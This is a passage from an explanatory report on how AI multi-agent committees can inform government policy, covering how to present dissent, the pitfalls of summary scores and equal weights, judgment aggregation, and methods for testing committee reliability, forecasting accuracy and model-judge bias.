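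Officials who receive five disagreements may put off the decision or pick the view they already held. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) offers some evidence on what readers do with a divided panel. In the study, 348 people in Japan made predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right 70 percent of the time.

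When all three advisers gave the same wrong answer, people whose own first answer was right kept it in only 21 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the task. That rose to 60 to 75 percent when one adviser disagreed with the other two. Dissent also made people less willing to adopt the majority's answer when it was right. On balance, people's answers were still more accurate after they saw a panel split two to one than before they saw any advice.

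Participants with five advisers became more accurate after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion. Part of the reason may be that a bare majority is less reliable, so following its advice helps less. The participants also made quick yes-or-no choices, one after another, and couldn't look anything up. A ministry has weeks and can request the reservoir's budget, so a divided panel should hinder it less.

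The objection is still a good reason to limit what goes on the first page. A dissent belongs there if it would change the decision if correct. The dissent about the reservoir qualifies. A disagreement over whether yields will fall by 7 or 9 percent probably doesn't, and it can go in an annex with the full reports. The IPCC similarly reports low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern.

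The chair can also point out which choices don't depend on the answer. The ministry could pay for the irrigation scheme's engineering survey now and wait to buy pumps until it knows whether the reservoir has funding.

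## What a single summary score hides

EarthLink's optional summary score runs from −1, when most of the specialists' verdicts are negative, to 1, when most are positive. Guo and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, "coarse sentiment score" and rank it below the detailed report. These warnings are sensible, but an official who is short of time will probably read only the score.

Neither their 2025 paper nor the supplement to *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change* gives a formula. The simplest candidate is a plain average, which the examples below assume. A verdict counts as +1 if the specialist expects its field to gain, −1 if it expects a loss and 0 if it expects no clear change. With *P* positive and *N* negative verdicts from *n* specialists,

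score = (*P* − *N*) / *n*

EarthLink may use another method, such as averaging the specialists' numerical evaluations. It may also not allow a score of zero, since its developers mention only positive and negative verdicts. A specialist that expects no change would then have to choose one or the other. The period the scores cover is also unclear, because the heading of the 2025 paper's illustration gives 2041 to 2060 while the caption refers to "the next 20 years".

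### Different prospects, similar scores

| Verdicts | Score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Five positive, five negative | 0 | Half the fields expect to lose |
| Ten of "no clear change" | 0 | Nobody expects to lose |
| Nine gains of 10 million roubles, one loss of 500 million | +0.8 | The net result is a loss of 410 million |
| Five positive, five negative, then two more from a field that gains | +0.17 | Only the membership has changed |

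The two cases have the same score, but in the first the ministry needs to find out who loses and why, while in the second it can probably move on to another problem.

The third case goes wrong because a plain average of verdicts counts a small gain and a huge loss as one vote each. Statisticians know this problem from composite indicators, which combine several measures into one index, usually to compare countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a method that gives a country +1 on any measure where it is above average by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 20 percent, a country 25 percent above the average gets the same mark as one 300 percent above it.

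Medical researchers have a similar rule against counting votes. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's manual for reviews of medical evidence, call it "unacceptable" to count studies by whether their results were statistically significant. Counting the direction of each result is a more acceptable fallback, and a reviewer can test whether the split might be due to chance, but that wouldn't help here. If ten independent verdicts were equally likely to go either way, a split of nine to one or wider would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so the ministry could be confident that most fields gain and still lose 410 million roubles.

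In the fourth case, the chair's choice of specialists changes the score. Suppose the chair divides farming into crops, livestock and food processing but leaves water as one field. Farming then gets three votes and water gets one, although nobody decided that farming matters three times as much. On a narrow topic, EarthLink's chair has to fill some of its ten places with related fields, and that choice can determine whether the score is positive.

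### How far chance can move the score

Suppose that each specialist is equally likely to return +1 or −1. Each verdict has a variance of 1, so the average of ten independent verdicts has a variance of 1/10 and a standard error (the typical distance from the long-run average) of √0.1, or about 0.32. The long-run average is 0, but about a third of such committees would score at least 0.4 or at most −0.4. A ministry that ran the committee once could easily mistake such a score for a clear result.

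Correlation between the verdicts increases the standard error. At a correlation of 0.5, ten specialists are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.74, which isn't much better than the 1 for a single verdict.

The difference between two scores includes the errors of both. For two separate committees of ten independent, evenly split specialists, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45. Their scores would have to differ by almost 0.9 on a 2-unit scale to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Using the same specialists for both regions may reduce this error, but only if their random errors tend to be the same for both.

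The split within a single committee isn't a reliable guide to the error in its score. For *n* independent verdicts, each either positive or negative, the usual formula for the error is √((1 − score²)/*n*). It gives zero for a unanimous committee, even if all the specialists share a mistake.

### Equal weights are still weights

A plain average gives a verdict about golf courses the same weight as one about drinking water, though it looks neutral because nobody has had to choose the weights. The OECD and European Commission handbook says that weights are "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them, and that equal weighting can hide a lack of evidence for the weights.

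The World Bank's country ratings show how much the choice of weights can matter. According to *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011), the Bank's staff rated countries in four areas: economic management, structural policies, social inclusion and governance. The Bank then combined the ratings into two indices. One, apparently only for presentation, gave each area a weight of 25 percent. The other, which guided the Bank's cheap lending to poor countries, gave 68 percent to governance, 24 percent to the average of the other three areas and 8 percent to the performance of the Bank's projects. A country with good economic policies and weak governance could score reasonably well on the first index but get less of this lending because of the second.

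Economists can defend the weights in some totals. Gross domestic product weights very different goods by their market prices, and economists have a theory of when those prices are a reasonable guide. Ravallion uses "mashup index" for a composite whose producer can choose both components and weights with little guidance from theory. Oxfam's guest post *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index* makes the same objection to a United Nations measure of poverty, comparing it to adding apples and oranges without knowing their relative price. EarthLink's score has the same problem because it has no price for converting a verdict on insurance into one on soil.

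Saisana and Tarantola (2002) define composite indicators as combinations of measures with no common unit and no obvious weights. EarthLink's lack of a correct formula is therefore a problem with composite indicators in general. Because there is no correct formula, the people who produce a score should publish the weights and defend them. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, want weights that are open to public scrutiny, take account of the trade-offs they create, and respect the preferences of the people concerned.

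Overlap between fields can change the weights without anyone noticing. If an agronomist and a food-security specialist both return a negative verdict because of the same fall in wheat yields, the average counts that fall twice. Giving less weight to verdicts that tend to agree can correct this, but it can also go wrong if they reflect different things. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The handbook raises the question of whether they measure the same thing or two aspects of innovation that each deserve full weight. Deciding this requires someone to consider what the measures mean, and for a committee that requires reading the reports.

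### When one group's gain cancels another's loss

Suppose an irrigation scheme helps farm owners, food processors and exporters but leaves fishing villages downstream with too little water. Three positive verdicts and one negative give a score of +0.5. The score would be the same whether or not the ministry planned to compensate the villages, so it can't show whether any of the gains reach them.

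A positive or negative verdict may not show whose interests it describes. EarthLink's published illustration, for example, covers insurance. More storms might bring insurers more business, so a specialist could call the change positive for the industry even though it would be negative for households paying higher premiums.

Different averages allow different amounts of offsetting. Suppose that farms and fishing villages each get a rating from 0 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and compare two versions of the scheme:

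| Version | Farms | Villages | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The geometric mean, here the square root of the two ratings multiplied together, penalises the unequal version. But it still lets the farms' gain offset part of the villages' loss, and it doesn't work with EarthLink's scale unless someone first converts the negative numbers. According to the OECD and European Commission handbook, both averages are unsuitable if an economic gain shouldn't offset a social or environmental loss. It suggests methods that compare options on each criterion separately. In their basic form, these keep only the order of the options, so they don't show whether one group's loss is slight or severe.

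This is a choice about fairness. If the ministry's rule is that no village may lose its water supply, the merged assessment should report whether the scheme breaks that rule, because an average can't show this.

### When the reasons contradict the conclusion

Counting votes can also produce a contradiction, even if every specialist reasons perfectly. Suppose the ministry should build the irrigation scheme only if the river will have enough water and irrigation will raise yields enough to cover the cost. The chair asks three specialists whether each condition holds, and then whether to build.

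| | Enough water? | Enough extra yield? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water specialist | Yes | No | No |
| Agronomist | No | Yes | No |
| Economist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each specialist's answers are consistent. A chair that wrote up the majority view on each question would tell the ministry that both conditions hold and that it shouldn't build. If the chair published only a score for the last column, readers wouldn't know that most specialists had accepted each reason for building.

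List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts where several judges must decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. In List and Pettit's more extreme example, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the cost is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three vote against the device. On EarthLink's scale, each condition would score +0.33 and the purchase −1.

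No other voting formula avoids the problem completely. List and Pettit considered rules that meet three conditions:

- the rule accepts any combination of individually consistent answers;
- it ignores who gave which answer;
- it treats every question the same way, using only the answers to that question.

They proved that no such rule can always give answers that are complete and consistent and that include everything that follows from them. Mongin (2018) reports in *Judgment Aggregation* that stronger theorems soon superseded this one.

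A committee can avoid the problem by giving up one of the requirements. It could decide the two reasons by majority vote and derive the conclusion from them, which gives "build". It could also let the water specialist settle the question about water and the agronomist the one about yields. This also gives "build" and makes better use of what each specialist knows, but one specialist's mistake could decide the outcome. Requiring a larger majority is safer but may settle nothing. With three linked questions, List and Pettit's rule requires more than two-thirds support for an answer, so a committee of three would have to be unanimous. In the irrigation example, the rule would leave all three questions open.

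List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgements, and forcing answers into that form causes much of the trouble. The chair could instead write that two of the three specialists expect enough water, two expect enough extra yield, and only one expects both. That statement contains no contradiction, and the ministry can see that it should next find out why the agronomist doubts the water supply and the water specialist doubts the yields.

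### Why people still want a score

The handbook quotes a description of two camps. "Aggregators" think a single figure can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of journalists and, through them, policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a set of separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook doesn't try to settle the dispute, but it recommends using composite indicators to start a discussion and accepts that they can be valid without objectively correct weights if the whole process is transparent.

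A score saves time, since few people can compare 40 long reports. Even Ravallion, a critic, accepts that an index can in principle be more informative than any of its components. Combining several measures may also reduce the effect of an error in one of them.

Averaging plus and minus signs is also an established practice in business surveys. Managers report how their own firms are doing, and statisticians subtract the percentage reporting a decline from the percentage reporting an improvement. Apart from a factor of 100, the arithmetic is the same as in the examples above. But these surveys repeat the same question over time, and each manager knows the firm being reported on. EarthLink's specialists give a language model's judgement about the future, and its chair may choose different fields for each topic, so a change in the score from one year to the next could reflect only a change in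 the committee's membership.

To compare scores or track trends, a team should keep the fields, briefs, baseline and model the same. If it has to change the model, it should run the old and new models on the same questions before joining the two series.

A summary score is probably best used for triage (deciding which reports to read first), because a mistake there may only delay a reading. But sorting by the average would put the case with the loss of 500 million near the bottom, since its score is +0.8. It would be safer to sort by the most serious loss that any specialist reports and use the average to order the rest.

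### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to print the distribution next to the score, as in "five better, none unchanged, five worse", so that readers can tell a split committee from an indifferent one. Naming the fields also helps. In the handbook's example, an index of technological achievement, Finland scored 74 and Japan 70 overall, but Finland scored 100 for university education and 19 for patents, while Japan scored 36 and 100. A government that wanted to improve its position would need to start from those separate scores.

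A distribution still doesn't show the size of any effect, so the assessment should also list gains and losses by group, with ranges. In the example with nine small gains, one line reading "fishing villages: −500 million roubles" would correct the impression left by +0.8. The amounts have to come from a source or a suitable model, because a specialist with neither may invent a figure that looks more reliable than a plus sign but isn't. Money is also a poor measure of some losses, since 10 million roubles means much more to poor households than to an exporter.

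Varying the weights shows whether the score depends on them. With six positive and four negative verdicts, the score is +0.2, but it turns negative if each of the four negative fields gets slightly more than 12.5 percent of the weight instead of 10. The European Commission and OECD handbook describes a more thorough procedure, in which a computer draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for each component, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and repeats this 10,000 times. With six positive and four negative verdicts, about 86 percent of these draws would give a positive score.

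The same test would make the nine-to-one case look almost completely secure. The score would turn negative in only about one draw in 3.6 million, because the single negative field would have to outweigh the other nine combined. But the plus and minus signs leave out the amounts, and changing the weights can't restore them.

The ministry can also choose the weights itself. In a method called budget allocation, each participant divides a fixed number of points among the components. According to the handbook, the method is suitable for up to 10 or 12 components. Officials should do this before they see the verdicts, or they may choose weights that favour the answer they want. They also shouldn't assume that residents would divide the points the same way.

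A separate rule can protect severe minority verdicts. If any specialist expects a loss above a set limit, or finds a condition that would rule the policy out, its verdict appears beside the score, however many others disagree. The ministry has to set the limit in advance, which is another value judgement. The main drawback is false alarms. If each of ten independent specialists wrongly raises an alarm 5 percent of the time, about 40 percent of assessments will contain at least one false alarm. Someone has to check the evidence behind each alarm, or officials will learn to ignore alarms.

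The last option is to publish the separate measures without a summary score, which Ravallion calls a "dashboard". This is the better choice for a single decision such as the Moscow irrigation scheme, since the ministry has nothing to rank and a table of disagreements already fits on one page. An official could still count the rows and announce that the verdict is favourable in three fields out of four. The chair can make that harder by listing the size of each gain or loss and the group affected in the same row as the verdict.

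## Checking whether a committee is reliable

Repeatability is how often a committee gives the same answer to the same question, and validity is whether the answer is right. If the ministry runs its Moscow committee again tomorrow, the table of gains and losses may come out different. The table may also come out the same every time and still be wrong, for example if all the specialists rely on a rainfall figure that is 10 percent too high.

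Repeatability is easier to measure, so its value can be overstated. *TVIR* (2026), which presents a system for writing illustrated research reports, reports that three rounds of scoring gave nearly the same results, so the differences between systems are unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores could still be biased, since a grader that always prefers long reports would also be consistent.

Switching to a newer model may not help much with repeatability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and measured reliability separately from accuracy. Its reliability score covers consistency between runs, tolerance of small changes in the task, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, the score improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

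### Why there is often no answer key

The ministry has to decide before anyone can know the state of Moscow's farms in 2050, and waiting wouldn't always help. If the ministry builds the irrigation scheme, it will never know what the harvests would have been without the scheme.

Comparing districts with and without irrigation schemes can mislead too. Suppose the ministry builds schemes only in districts with good soil. Harvests there may be higher even if the irrigation does nothing. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are approaching this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Unlike a ministry, a player can reload a saved game, change only one decision and see what difference it makes.

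A forecast can also change what happens. Zeng, Voinov and colleagues (2026) make this point about long-range scenarios in *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)*. If the ministry cancels the scheme because the committee predicts an empty river, nobody will find out whether the scheme would have failed.

A team therefore has to collect several weaker kinds of evidence and check whether they support the same conclusion. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report supported by the Australian government, recommends this approach. It also recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and moving gradually towards situations where a failure would do harm.

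### Eight tests, in order

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole committee | How far the answer depends on chance | Whether the usual answer is right |
| Shuffle the reports | Whether the chair favours what it reads first or last | Whether it weighs the content well |
| Remove one specialist at a time | Which reports change the conclusion | Whether they should, or which field is missing |
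| Plant a checkable error | Whether the chair checks that kind of fact | Whether it would notice poor judgement |
| Swap which side has the better argument | Whether the chair follows the argument | Which side is right |
| Compare with a single agent | Whether the committee adds anything | Whether either is good enough to use |
| Score forecasts against outcomes | Accuracy on short-term questions | Accuracy about 2050, or about policies nobody tried |
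| Have outside experts review blind | Faults that people in the field recognise | Mistakes that the whole field shares |

The reruns come first because most of the other tests compare two versions of the committee's work, and a team can't interpret a difference between versions until it knows how much identical runs differ. Expert reviewers are expensive, so they come last, after the team has used the cheaper tests to find and remove the obvious faults.

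### Ten reruns of the Moscow committee

Each rerun should start from the ministry's question alone, so that the chair picks the fields and writes the briefs again. Rerunning only the merge would hide any variation in those earlier steps.

The sources can vary widely between runs of the same prompt. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of a commercial research agent on an identical prompt. It measures the overlap between two reports as the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. The median overlap was about 0.12 for the organisations, AI models and other entities named, and just over 0.01 for the web pages cited. Further runs kept adding new names. Two runs of a committee could likewise reach the same verdict from almost entirely different sources, so a team should compare the sources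 as well as the verdicts.

The same measure works for lists of specialists. If one run's list is agronomy, water, soils and energy, and another's is agronomy, water, labour and trade, the lists share two of six fields, an overlap of 0.33.

One run is a poor guide to what an agent can do, because success also varies between runs. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, reran two leading agents, GPT and Claude, on 20 tasks with different random noise. A further run solved the task 85 percent of the time when the first run had solved it, and 30 percent of the time when the first run had failed.

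Suppose the ministry adds a question it can check soon, such as whether the river will be too low next July to supply the irrigation scheme. Over ten runs (the numbers are invented), the committee puts the probability at 0.8 twice, 0.7 three times, 0.6 twice, 0.4 twice and 0.3 once. The average is 0.6, and seven of the ten runs predict a shortage.

Ten runs make 45 pairs. In 21 pairs both runs predict a shortage, and in 3 pairs neither does, so 24 pairs agree, or 53 percent. That is hardly better than tossing coins, which agree half the time. Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that makes this easier to see:

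consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs that give one of two possible results. The measure is 0 for an even split and 1 when all the runs agree. Rabanser and colleagues apply it to success and failure, but it works for any yes-or-no verdict. If *p* is 0.7, the committee's consistency is 0.16.

Ten runs are a small sample, and a seven-to-three split is compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The team can still look for the cause of the split, for example by fixing the list of specialists, rerunning the rest and seeing whether the answers come closer together.

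Suppose the chair appointed an infrastructure specialist only in the three runs that gave low probabilities, and that specialist discovered that an existing dam upstream releases water in dry summers. The team should then add infrastructure to the list of fields and repeat the test.

### Changing one thing at a time

For the next four tests, the team saves one set of reports and reruns only the chair.

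To test whether the order of the reports affects the chair's output, a team with five reports can use five orders that put each report in each position once. Repeating the original order several times helps the team distinguish an effect of position from ordinary variation. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models chose the better of two answers, and in 55.4 percent of cases they chose a different winner after the researchers swapped the order. That result is a reason to run the test, but not an estimate of the effect on a chair, because those models date from 2024 and a chair doesn't have to pick one winning report.

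Removing specialists one at a time shows whose reports affect the result. If the river forecast stays the same without the water report, the chair may have ignored that report, or another specialist may have supplied the same facts. Removing both specialists' reports would help distinguish these cases.

To plant the error, the team could copy RI-Bench's method, changing 20,000 hectares of irrigated land to 60,000 in one report and leaving the correct figure in the land register. The team should record whether the chair repeats the error, silently corrects it or points it out. It should also include some runs with no planted error, because a chair that questions every figure will catch the false one too.

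A missing source is harder to spot than a wrong number because a fluent report reads just as well without it. Rabanser and colleagues test agents by making their tools fail on purpose. Testers can do the same to a committee by blocking an important document and checking whether the merged assessment mentions that it is missing. They can also put a decisive fact deep inside a long attachment, where an agent that reads only the summary won't see it.

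The argument swap, another design from RI-Bench, gives the specific evidence first to the report predicting a shortage and then to the opposing report. A chair that reaches the same conclusion both times may be relying on its own prior view, or on the number of specialists on each side. The team should choose a question where the evidence is fairly balanced, since a chair would be right to reject even a well-written case for something false. A person should confirm which report in each pair is stronger.

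### Comparing forecasts with what happened

The single-agent baseline should run several times too, because small differences take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for coding agents on a set of 500 tasks. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

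Past questions have known outcomes, but the model may have seen the answers in training, as with the seed questions used for weighting. Zeng and colleagues warn that nobody can rule this out when a model is asked to "predict" 2020 to 2026 from what people knew in 2019. Web search can also leak answers, since an article from 2025 can reveal what happened in 2024, so a team that uses past cases should also block later documents.

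Questions that will resolve soon avoid both leaks. The ministry could ask about next month's river flow, this year's harvest or a budget vote in the autumn. Before the outcome is known, someone has to save each forecast with its date and write down what will count as a yes.

Now suppose July comes and the river has enough water. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the committee's average forecast of 0.6 gets 0.6², or 0.36. The ten separate runs score 0.388 on average. The two figures always fit together in the same way:

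average score of the runs = score of their average forecast + variance between the runs

The variance between the runs is 0.028. This is the part of the error that comes from poor repeatability, and averaging the runs removes it. The remaining 0.36 comes from bad luck or from mistakes that the runs share, and more reruns won't reduce it. The team should also compare the committee with the historical rate. If the river ran short in three of the last ten Julys, a forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.09.

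One river can't settle the matter, because a good forecaster who answers 0.6 should see no shortage 40 percent of the time. Here are five invented questions:

| Question | Outcome | Committee | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| River too low in July | No | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wheat harvest below last year's | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Irrigation budget cut | No | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| More unfilled farm jobs by autumn | Yes | 0.7 | 0.6 |
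| Frost in June | No | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Brier score | | 0.102 | 0.098 |

The single agent wins narrowly. Without the river question, the committee would win easily, by 0.038 to 0.083. If the gap between the two varies this much from question to question, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.02 would take well over 100 questions.

### AI and human forecasters in 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. However, the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate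 from them.

Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected that the human forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Its *Not So Fast* also cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its point about prices matters for policy committees because no market prices the state of Moscow's farms in 2050, and a system that does well by following markets may do worse on such questions.

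More recent evidence compares bots and people on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That lead was far too small to be statistically significant, and was down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker members can make an AI team worse.

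Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions behind these results lean towards the shortest horizons. Policy questions also tend to be about what will happen if a government acts. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers he consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. A good Brier score on next month's river flow is therefore useful evidence about the committee's calibration, but weak evidence about the quality of its advice on a scheme that will run for decades.

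### Blind reviewers and model judges

Outside experts can judge parts of an assessment that can't be scored against an outcome, such as whether the water specialist used a suitable model. They should receive the committee's assessment, the single agent's and, if possible, one by human analysts, all in the same format and without names. EarthLink's developers had several scientists score its climate analyses, but didn't do the same for the committee.

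Each reviewer should write down a verdict before talking to the others, because their disagreement is informative. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two language researchers judged 400 pairs of answers and agreed on 66.5 percent. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48. If experts on Moscow's farms agree no better than that, a small difference in the average scores they give means little.

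Expert time is scarce, so developers often use another language model as the judge, but it may favour text from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues compared the support that different judges gave to the same answers. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote the answer gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families, although no judge graded its own text. One likely reason is familiarity, since text from a judge's own family was much easier for it to predict.

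When testing judges for bias, it is important to compare them on the same text. A simpler method, comparing how one judge treats different model families, made Qwen's judge look strongly biased mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

Not every AI judge favours its own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was biased against its own by 2.8 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that naming the writer can also bias a judge in either direction. Better models may not solve these problems, since *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites evidence that judging biases grow in stronger reasoning models.

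Choosing a judge from another company reduces family preference, but a judge that makes the same error about soil as the committee will still give a wrong answer a high mark. A team that uses a model judge should hide the names, show each pair of texts in both orders and have people grade a sample of the same texts. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the panel of judges matched the human consensus 57 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for always giving the most common answer.

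### What one agent's grades established

Zeng and colleagues' *Agentic World Analysis* shows both the uses and the limits of a grading agent. Their system uses a panel of AI experts to explore possible futures, and they tried it on the Dutch nitrogen crisis, in which farm emissions exceed European Union limits. Agents representing a farmers' union, the European Commission, an environmental group, the media and the agriculture minister proposed policies in three rounds, each covering five years. Three expert agents assessed the social, environmental and economic effects, and another agent turned their analyses into scenarios.

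A Qwen model generated the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them. Claude itself proposed the seven criteria and the scale of strong, adequate and weak. It rated the scenarios strong on four criteria, adequate on three and weak on none.

Claude's grading did find real faults. The minister had enacted every policy alone, even though the scenario described a legislature in gridlock, and each round offered only two possible futures. Zeng and colleagues confirm the limitations Claude identified, and an agent that finds such faults quickly is useful.

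The grades are much weaker evidence that the scenarios are good. Without human grades or planted faults for comparison, nobody can tell whether Claude would have called a bad scenario weak. Claude also made at least one questionable statement. It attributed the stable endings of both storylines to "editorial choices" about which future to follow, but the software had picked at least one of those futures at random.

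Claude rated the use of evidence as strong, but its instructions were to cite the system's own output files. Readers can use those files to check that a claim matches the system's notes, but not that the notes match the original paper. When the system's reading agent can't get a paper's full text, it uses the abstract and title instead. Readers can't tell from a citation alone whether the agent read the full text.

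A reviewer has to open some of the sources to check whether they support the report's statements. *TVIR* scores each pair of a factual statement and its citation as 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how well the source supports the statement. An official could score 20 important statements this way in an afternoon. This scoring won't reveal a relevant source that the committee never cited, so the test with a blocked document is still necessary.

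Claude's output included a warning not to confuse "high narrative coherence with high predictive reliability". Zeng and colleagues propose that human experts audit the AI evaluation before anyone uses the results. They are less worried about repeatability, arguing that readers judge a paper by its evidence and logic, not by whether its author could produce the same text again. That is reasonable for wording, but if one run recommends the irrigation scheme and the next rejects it, the ministry needs to know before funding it.

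### Records and the signature

An official who questions a figure in the assessment should be able to trace it back to its source. Zeng and colleagues' system keeps a ledger of sources, evidence, claims and assumptions, with a separate label for every item, and saves a checkpoint whenever it selects a future. A policy committee should keep:

- the question, the date, and the version and settings of every model;
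- the fields the chair chose and rejected, with its reasons;
- every brief, and a copy of each document the specialists opened, with a note of whether they had the full text;
- each specialist's first report and any revisions;
- the order in which the chair read the reports, and its drafts;
- the test results, including the failures, and any changes that people made.

Copies matter because web pages change, and links alone may not let anyone reconstruct what a specialist read.

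A named official should sign the assessment. An AI chair can't answer to a parliament or a court, and the company that supplied the model didn't choose the question. In a large ministry, the heads of water and agriculture could each sign the findings for their field, but one person should be responsible for the whole, including any gaps between fields. That person needs enough time to read the strongest dissent and the authority to reject the assessment, because otherwise the signature only gives the public someone to blame.

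Governments are still working out their rules for AI agents. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews about how organisations deploy and govern agents. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by a new OECD working group of government officials, covers the public sector and gives the members' views, not the OECD's official position. The group wants governments to maintain standards of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" when agents act for them, and warns that AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

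The group describes agentic systems as systems where a person sets the goal and boundaries but doesn't direct each step. For a policy committee, the boundaries should at least cover which fields the chair must include, which sources it may use and when it has to stop and ask. The official who signs the assessment should approve these boundaries before the first run. If the supplier changes the model, the team should repeat the tests before the official signs another assessment.
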